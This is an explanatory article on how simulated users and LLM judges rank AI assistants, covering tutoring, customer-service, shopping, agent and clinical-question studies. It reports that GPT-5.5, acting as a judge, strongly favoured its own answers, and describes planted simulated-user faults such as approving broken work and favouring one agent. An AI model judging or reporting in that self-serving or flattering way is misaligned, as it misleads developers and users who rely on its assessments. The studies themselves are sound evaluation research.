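| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Someone choosing between models needs the last column. In tutoring, the values of Kendall's tau imply that the simulator without a profile put 34 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order as people did, compared with 31 when it had the interaction-style profile. The three-pair difference could easily be chance, but the profile wasn't needed to get the order right. In document writing, the simulator with the full profile got only 23 of the 36 pairs right, and guessing would get 18 on average.

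In document writing, though, people rated most of the assistants too similarly to give a clear ranking. Seven of the nine had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and only the two Phi-3 models, small open models from Microsoft, had lower ones. If the ratings of one assistant have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its average over 51 conversations is uncertain by about 0.2, more than half the width of that range. Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their ranks, was 0.93 on the same nine assistants. A simulator can achieve most of that correlation just by rating the two Phi-3 models well below the others.

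The simulator did much better on the finished documents than on the conversations. When people and GPT-4o rated the documents, rho over the nine assistants was 0.90 with the full profile and 0.57 without one. This is the study's best evidence that a profile can improve a ranking of models.

The correlations for single conversations are low partly because people's ratings differ so much. When two workers used the same assistant on the same writing topic, their ratings differed by more than a point in 42% of cases. In tutoring, the figure was 56%.

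GPT-4o also rated the real conversations, which helps to separate the effect of the judge from that of the simulated user. Across the 27 groups, its ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at a rho of 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing. With simulated conversations, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. Simulating the user therefore reduced agreement with people slightly in tutoring and more in document writing, where the user has to supply much of the content.

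The test may make the profiles look more accurate than they are, because each one came from a conversation with the same assistant that the simulated user then talked to. A student who struggled and got annoyed with a bad tutor would have a profile describing someone who struggles and gets annoyed. The simulated conversation with that tutor would then probably go badly too, partly because the profile already reflected the tutor's failings. Dou and colleagues don't measure the size of this effect.

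They avoided the problem when they ranked 18 assistants with their best simulators, because every assistant met the same profiles. GPT-5 came first, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. But people had never rated the newer models, and many of the scores are very close. In document writing, 17 of the 18 had conversation ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. Some results are odd enough to need a human check. Simulated students reached the right answer 48% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, run with almost no time to reason, and 84% with Phi-4, a much smaller open model. Each simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with five or six dollars in a human study, but the evidence supporting the ranking comes from nine older models that were mostly easier to tell apart.

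### Real people in the customer's place

Simulated users can distort results more in customer service tests. In tau-bench, a widely used test released in 2024, an AI agent runs the service desk of a shop or an airline. The agent can look up and change records and must follow company policy. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. The agent passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received any information the task requires. The score therefore measures task completion rather than preference, and the simulated customer affects it only through what it types.

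In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three different people attempted each task, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The people were paid participants in the United States who acted out the instructions they were given and were not making real requests of their own.

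To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they seek or express clarity, and how they react to errors. For each habit within these, a program counts how often it occurs in the simulated conversations (M) and the human ones (H), mostly by matching words and patterns. The score is

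match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a match of 100 × 2/30, or about 7. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's, for a match of about 48.

For the fifth score, which covers outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, average the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, and subtract this average from 100. They calculate the sixth score the same way, using the gap between the ratings that models and people gave in a survey after each conversation. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2.

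Most simulated customers were too helpful. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode, and couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method, and thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. When an agent made a mistake, people tended to repeat themselves or complain, whereas simulated customers often apologised and suggested something else.

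This made the tasks easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. With four models trained specifically to imitate users or people, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the four models' trouble following the instructions, which is consistent with the models' low index scores.

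Simulated ratings of the experience were also too high. When GPT-5.1 answered the survey about the same conversations, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. tau-bench's own pass/fail scores were little better as a measure of satisfaction. People considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Some disagreement is expected, since a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record, and other researchers have found errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

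Zhou, Sun and colleagues couldn't report whether any of this would change the order of the agents, because people talked only to GPT-5.2. They also ran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent to see whether the simulators kept their order on the index, but no people took part.

The agents' ranking would change only if some agents gained more than others, which could happen if their strengths differ. Suppose agent A is good at getting details out of terse customers and completes 66% of tasks with people, while agent B completes 60%. With simulated customers who volunteer everything, A's skill matters less, so A might complete 75% and B 78%.

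The index also isn't designed to find the simulator that would rank agents best. A developer who picked simulators by the index would have rejected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the most accurate outcomes. It had one of the lowest index scores, 60.3, because it didn't talk much like a customer. But the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8 points, and its success rates with separate groups of people differed from each other by the same amount.

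### Which simulator, which task and which speaker

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much the agent's score depends on the model that plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 of tau-bench's retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate varied by nearly 9 points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

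A sweep normally uses the same simulator for every agent, so this needn't change how the agents rank. It matters more when a developer compares a new agent's score with one that another team published using a different simulator. Contamination may also explain part of the range, since the newer models could have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

For the human comparison, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each task and counting the successes. They recruited people from nine groups, defined by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person attempted four tasks.

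The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50%, by design, with simulated customers on the same tasks. With people, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and in 39.0% of attempts at the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

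Some of this pattern would appear even if real and simulated customers behaved identically. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and after that it will probably do better with the next group of customers, real or simulated. The difficulty levels do seem unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. Zhou, Sun and colleagues set difficulty by averaging over all their simulators, which greatly reduces this problem.

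The differences between speakers are harder to dismiss, because every group had the same tasks and levels. Seshadri and colleagues compared white participants who said they mostly used Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
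| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The difference in success between the dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The groups also differed in race, so dialect may not be the whole cause. The last row comes from only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. The simulated users differed from Indian participants by an average of 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English.

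Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones. In most of the failures with real customers, the customer had misunderstood or left out part of the task. An agent's score therefore depends more on coping with confused customers in real conversations than in simulated ones.

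Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, GPT-4o, so they also can't say whether the order of agents changes, as they acknowledge. Nor does the study show whether the best agent for one group of speakers would also be the best for another. It does show that a single average can hide an 11-point difference between groups, which is a different problem from a wrong ranking.

### Making simulated users more realistic

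The easiest fix is a better prompt, but the results so far are mixed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated when the agent made errors. On 50 tasks, politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

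Seshadri and colleagues tried two smaller changes. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the average gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 points for Indian participants. It increased the gap by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and a home city, which is roughly what a short persona does, reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. A developer without human data couldn't have known which of these changes would help.

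Simulators that learn from real conversations do better. For *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. The researchers secretly sent about a fifth of the conversations to a recommender designed to misread keywords and go off on tangents. Afterwards, participants reviewed each conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn.

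The researchers then compared three simulators. One had only a prompt, another received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was a model trained further on the human conversations. They checked each simulator in three ways:

1. Did its habits, such as message length and how often it accepted a recommendation, match people's overall?
2. Could a trained classifier tell its conversations from human ones?
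3. Did it react realistically to a recommender unlike the one in its training data?

The two simulators that used human data matched people's habits more closely than the third did. The classifier detected all three, giving their conversations an average 0.4% probability of being human. Even a simple program that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

The third check matters most for ranking, because a simulated user who responds the same way to good and bad service can't rank anything. The prompt-only simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad recommender. The other two became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had, although their human data came only from the good recommender.

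This still isn't a test of ranking, because the study compared only two recommenders and the researchers had made one of them bad on purpose. The result is therefore little evidence about recommenders of similar quality. In Google's announcement of the dataset, Meshi and Goldman (2026) say it is still an open question how realistic a simulator must be to train a good agent.

*ConvApparel* also tested how well outsiders could judge shoppers' satisfaction. An LLM judge's turn-by-turn estimates had a Kendall's tau of only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. People who only read the conversations did no better, at 0.16, yet they and the judge agreed with each other at 0.58. A developer who validated this judge against hired readers would therefore overestimate how well it measures the satisfaction of the people having the conversations. The judge did rate the good recommender above the bad one,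 as shoppers had, but it exaggerated the difference.

Other teams have trained simulators to be more realistic or to rate assistants more as people do. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for replies that were hard to tell from a real user's, and an LLM judge found its replies more human-like than those produced by other training methods. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators rated the assistants in SimulatorArena's human conversations, and their ratings correlated better with people's than prompted simulators' ratings did. That correlation was across individual conversations, so it doesn't show that the ranking of the nine assistants improved.

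### A test with 283 people

The clearest evidence of a benefit to real users comes from a training study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users. The simplest simulated user was a model told to role-play a user, and the most realistic was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and said which they preferred.

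| Comparison | People | Automated benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against the original | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the realistic simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the realistic simulator, against role-play | 57.3% | 63.9% |

The WildBench benchmark uses 1,024 conversations from real users and has LLM judges check the next answer against a list of requirements. It ranked the three assistants in an order consistent with people's preferences but made every gap between them larger than people did. It also gave the role-play assistant a small lead over the original that people didn't confirm. Using real users' inputs may be one reason the order was consistent.

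A ranking based on the role-playing simulator would have been misleading here. The assistant trained with that simulator scored higher in conversations with it after training, but people liked the assistant no better than the original. Its scores dropped sharply when Suh and colleagues paired it with the realistic simulator, while the assistant trained with the realistic simulator also did well with role-playing users it had not encountered in training. In this case, the more realistic simulator better predicted which assistant people would prefer. But the case is unusual because the assistant was trained with the same simulator that gave it inflated scores, whereas most developers want to compare models that other companies trained in other ways.

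It also helped to add short persona descriptions, such as "Be Impatient", to the role-play and to start from real users' opening messages. The assistant trained this way beat the original in 61.3% of WildBench comparisons, but lost to the one trained with the realistic simulator in 58.5%. People didn't judge the persona-trained assistant.

### Do realistic simulators rank agents better?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this more directly. Most of the researchers work at Arena, which has records of people using agents to build web apps, games, designs and other projects of their own. Six simulators replayed 351 of these sessions with nine agents. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of the agents with a ranking based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

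Both rankings were based on users' reactions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each user message after the first. An agent gained a point when the user accepted its work or ended the session, and lost a point when the user corrected or rejected its work. Each agent's score was its total points divided by the number of reactions. The researchers also scored how closely each simulator matched real users' behaviour overall, and how well it kept to the goals, requirements and character of the specific user it was replaying.

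| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Match with users overall | Match with the particular user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Terra with a profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with a profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| Method from tau-bench's successor, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

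All the scores run from 0 to 100, and the ranking score reflects both the order of the agents and the gaps between them. The SimulatorArena simulator was the best for ranking but was less realistic than Sonnet 5 on both other measures. It ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way as real sessions did (tau 0.67), compared with about 26 for Sonnet 5 (tau 0.44). Across the six simulators, the match with users overall was almost unrelated to the ranking score. Six simulators are too few to rule out a connection, but a developer who chose the most realistic one here would not have picked the best for ranking.

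The reference order is based on what real users did with their own projects, which is a great advantage over role-play. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted their reactions, and nobody asked the users which agent they preferred. The same model also labelled the simulated reactions, so its mistakes could make the two orders look more alike than they are.

One replayed request suggests why even a plausible simulated user has difficulty ranking agents. A real user had asked for a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. In the replays, one agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while another only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

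Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users to test whether existing measures of realism would detect them. The faults included approving broken work, giving up early and favouring one particular agent. Measures from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. Some combined scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work. All four sets of measures missed the favouritism, although it moved the favoured agents up the ranking. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed the faults and the measures together. They detected the favouritism by comparing the ranking with the order from real sessions, so a developer can run that check only after real people have used the agents.

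## Medical questions from clinicians and the public

In medicine, it matters whether a ranking reflects which answers people prefer, which are correct, or which lead to better decisions, because these can differ. A doctor may prefer a thorough answer that contains a mistake, and a patient may not act on correct advice. In one of two large studies published in 2026, specialists compared AI tools on questions that other doctors had asked during their work. In the other, members of the public used a chatbot to decide what to do about an illness described to them.

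### Questions that doctors asked during care

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, and physicians in the United States send it more than a million questions a day. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,600 of these questions from one week in June 2026, 100 from each of 36 specialties. Typical questions are what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, or how soon after a birth to recheck a patient's blood sugar. The sample left out follow-up questions and requests for paperwork or translation, and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly reworded every question to protect privacy, so the inputs are tidier than what the doctors typed.

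OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models with web search (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) answered the questions. The raters were 149 practising physicians, who judged answers to questions from their own specialty. They saw two identically formatted answers, without the systems' names, and said which was better, and by how much, on five qualities. Two-thirds of the raters saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. The physicians together made 1,156 comparisons across 620 questions.

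The table gives each system's win difference when raters saw only the text. The win difference is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Verifiability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −8.6 | −3.8 |
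| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −18.0 | −30.2 |

First and last place are clear on every quality. The middle ranks are less clear, especially on accuracy, where physicians rated Gemini and Claude about equal in 45% of their direct comparisons. Physicians also differed considerably from each other. Two physicians who rated the same pair came within one step of each other on the five-point scale about three-quarters of the time, compared with 52% if they had chosen at random. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on verifiability.

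The specialists who rated the answers hadn't asked the questions. Unlike many Chatbot Arena voters, they could check the answers, but they had never met the patients. Feng and colleagues concede that this may make the ratings of clinical utility less reliable.

### Who ran the comparison

OpenEvidence, whose own product won, supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These steps protect the analysis from bias, but they can do little about bias in the choice of questions or in who replied. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation.

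Favouritism alone is unlikely to explain OpenEvidence's lead. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among account holders. The tool still led on questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, although its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points.

A study published the same month by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found the opposite. General-purpose models beat both OpenEvidence and a rival specialist tool, UpToDate Expert AI, on benchmark questions and on 100 questions based on real physician queries (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Three physicians from a group of 12 reviewed each answer to those 100 questions. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of failing to disclose a conflict of interest, saying they had earlier asked for access to its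 system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, so in each study the kind of tool that won was the kind the questions had been written for. Doctors may well send different questions to different tools. The study designs also differed, since the NYU physicians scored answers one at a time against a rubric, with no known matching by specialty. Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Until someone does, an automated ranking of clinical tools could agree with one set of physicians and contradict the other.

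### The same answers judged by language models

Feng and colleagues gave the text-only pairs to the three general-purpose models and asked for ratings on the same five qualities. They gave each model a very short persona, that of an expert US physician. The questions and answers stayed the same, so only the judge changed.

The LLM judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best system but disagreed about the order of the rest. The table gives the Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the specialists', averaged over the five qualities. Four systems make six pairs for each quality, or 30 in all, and the average tau determines how many of these pairs each judge ordered as the specialists did.

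| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the specialists' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of LLM judges | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Guessing would get 15 pairs right on average. Half of the pairs involve OpenEvidence, so a judge that ranked it first on every quality would also get 15 right, even if it got all the other pairs wrong. If Gemini did rank it first each time, it matched the specialists' order on only 7 of the other 15 pairs, which is no better than chance. GPT-5.5 and the panel got fewer than 15 pairs right, so each must have ranked something above OpenEvidence at least once.

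GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although the specialists had ranked them last. All the judges tended to report larger win differences than the specialists did. A developer who looked only at the size of these differences would have been most confident where the judges disagreed with the specialists.

These correlations are coarse, though. Reversing one pair on one quality moves the average by 0.067, so the difference between Gemini and the panel equals eight such reversals. Some of the specialists' orderings are also nearly ties. When Feng and colleagues repeated their analysis with the ratings grouped by physician, Gemini and Claude swapped places on accuracy.

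A ranking of four systems can also easily get a fairly high tau by luck. A random order has a tau of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging over five unrelated qualities would lower the standard deviation to 0.22, but a judge that rates an answer highly for accuracy usually rates it highly for completeness too, so the right figure is between the two. Gemini's 0.467 is about two standard deviations above zero at best and less than one at worst. The study is decent evidence that these judges could identify a clear winner, but weak evidence about which judge is best.

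### How a panel can do worse than its best member

Evaluators often use a panel of judges to offset the quirks of a single judge. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided each voter is right more often than not and they err independently. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time.

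Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 74% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. If the two weaker judges learned the same habits in training and always vote alike, they decide every vote, and the panel is right only 60% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independent. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer was the standard. A formula from survey sampling then converts the judges' shared errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

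effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an r of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences the panel reached 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

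Using judges from different companies barely helped, since the three most similar pairs of judges were all from different companies. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped either. A preference task gave a similar result, with a panel equivalent to 1.99 votes.

Shared errors may not fully explain the panel's poor result in the medical comparison. The three judges' taus average 0.18, so the panel did worse than its average member as well as its best one. This can happen when a panel averages scores and one judge gives much larger score gaps than the others. If two judges score Claude 5 points above GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 scores itself 40 points above Claude, the average puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 10. This may have happened here, given how strongly GPT-5.5 favoured itself. With so few systems, the result could also be due to chance.

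Panels of LLM judges do agree well with experts on some medical tasks. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten LLM judges checked whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. For one of the two summarising systems, the panel agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, and it clearly beat every individual LLM judge. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a Spearman's rho of 0.68 between a panel of LLM judges and the main expert panel on diagnoses for hospital patients. A second group of human experts, who rescored 30 of the cases, reached only 0.40.

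The difference may come from the kind of mistake involved. A summary either mentions a drug allergy or it doesn't, so a judge that gets this wrong has probably overlooked something, and the other judges can correct it. But judging which of two sound answers is more useful to a cardiologist depends on taste, and models trained in similar ways may have similar tastes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Across 13 studies, the correlation between LLM judges' scores and experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low values were concentrated in open-ended counselling and in clinical writing judged on several criteria at once.

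### Preferred answers and correct ones

Specialists' accuracy ratings are an imperfect measure of correctness. The specialists compared two answers without an answer key, in a median of about two minutes, and the length of the answers seems to have affected their verdicts. Claude's accuracy score was +7 points when its answer was the longer one and −21 when it was the shorter. Gemini's scores were +6 and −26, and GPT-5.5's were +2 and −23. Models may write more on questions they can answer more accurately, so some of this difference could be real, but raters may also have taken thoroughness as a sign of accuracy. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain why it ranked last.

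Preference counts for even more when clinicians both ask the question and judge the answer. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Chatbot Arena for verified clinicians. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Only a third of the questions resembled the factual recall that medical exams test. Many others were about treatment, and some asked for help with paperwork or with explaining a disease to a family. About a fifth of the conversations had more than one turn. Feng and colleagues' sample excluded paperwork requests and follow-ups.

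Voters explained 153 of their choices. About a third of the explanations cited depth and detail, a fifth cited accuracy, and a tenth cited references or up-to-date guidelines. Clinicians may still care a lot about accuracy, since good models often both give correct answers, and voters then have to choose on other grounds. But Wu and colleagues warn that voters may favour wrong answers that are persuasive, and we can't tell from the votes how often that happens.

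Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that there is insufficient evidence that any of these tools improves patients' outcomes. Feng and colleagues also say the field still has to measure the effect on clinical judgement and patients.

### What happened when the public used a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured decisions directly, though only in an experiment. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in autumn 2024 and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

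The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
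| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions the user then listed, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, and averaged 0.55 to 0.67 relevant conditions. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the course of action, which 43% of responses overall got right. The control group used none of the three models, so even an accurate ranking of them would have left out the option that did best at recognising the illness.

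The table also shows that information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Models suggested about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users had trouble telling which ones were. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

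Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two models did, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences in how often the models mentioned one are within the margin of error, so the reversal isn't firm. Still, an LLM judge that read the transcripts and rewarded correct content might have ranked Command R+ first, even though its users benefited least.

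The conversations in this study were natural, but the participants weren't ill. They worked from cases the researchers had written, which made it possible to judge which decisions were right. A participant who was asked whether their neck felt stiff could only check the text. They also felt none of the fear or urgency of a real emergency. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests of language models usually start after someone has turned a patient's experience into a clear case, and calls the missing stage the preformulation gap. Bean and colleagues' participants had to choose what to pass on, but they didn't have to notice symptoms or put them into words. Real patients might do worse because they have to do both, or better because they know their own bodies.

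The models are also old. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether later gains on medical benchmarks will reach users, and progress on care-seeking advice has been uneven even when models are tested without users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best model was right 74% of the time. Models released since then may do better, but a higher score for the model alone wouldn't show that users would benefit, because GPT-4o alone already scored 94.7% on naming conditions.

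### Simulated patients

Before testing a medical chatbot on people, a developer would probably try exam questions or simulated patients, and Bean and colleagues tried both. They scored the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Some models scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded.

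GPT-4o played the simulated patients. It received each scenario with instructions to act as a person without medical knowledge, consult one of the three chatbots and then answer the same two questions. There were 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and chatbot. Like the simulated customers in tau-bench, these patients did too well, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

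The second figure would have misled a developer about whether chatbots help. The published odds imply that at most about 48% of the control group named a relevant condition, so the simulation suggests that people do better with a chatbot than with a search engine, whereas real users did worse with a chatbot. A fairer test would have included simulated patients without a chatbot, since GPT-4o might have recognised the illness unaided.

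Simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Bean and colleagues describe the simulated results as only weakly predictive of people's results. Their regression slope for GPT-4o was 0.33. Because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, this slope means that real users did roughly 33 points better on scenarios that the simulated patients got right than on those they got wrong. That is useful information about which cases are hard, but with ten scenarios the margin of error was 25 points, and the slopes for the other two models could be zero. For naming conditions, all three slopes were close to zero or slightly negative, so the simulated results didn't help predict which cases people would find difficult.

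These results don't show whether simulated patients can predict which model helps people most, because Bean and colleagues compared simulated and real results across scenarios within each model, not between models. The three groups of users also made equally good decisions and differed only modestly in the conditions they listed, so there was little difference to predict. A proper test would need more models, with different effects on people's decisions.

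More recent simulated patients are better in some respects. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients simulated by several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people trained to act as patients in respiratory cases. The models reproduced the clinical content well but differed from the people in conversational style and emotional expression. For ranking chatbots, accurate clinical content could even be a drawback, because a simulated patient who reports every symptom doesn't show whether the chatbot would have asked about them.

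## What judges and people reward in data analyses, stories and personalised answers

The medical comparison didn't establish why the LLM judges and the specialists disagreed. The judges may have been biased, rewarding something people don't value, or people may have missed mistakes the judges caught. The two groups may have answered different questions, or people may vary so much that no judge could match most of them. A developer needs to know which explanation is right, because a biased judge should be corrected or replaced, whereas one that catches mistakes people overlook is worth keeping alongside the human votes.

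### Telling bias from a taste people share

The simplest test keeps an answer's content the same, changes one feature, and compares how often people and judges choose each version. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. A model wrote each answer once in markdown and once in plain prose. Five LLM judges and two people, Soumik and a volunteer, compared the two versions. The people chose the one they would rather read and use. The table covers the 30 pairs that everyone judged.

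| | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

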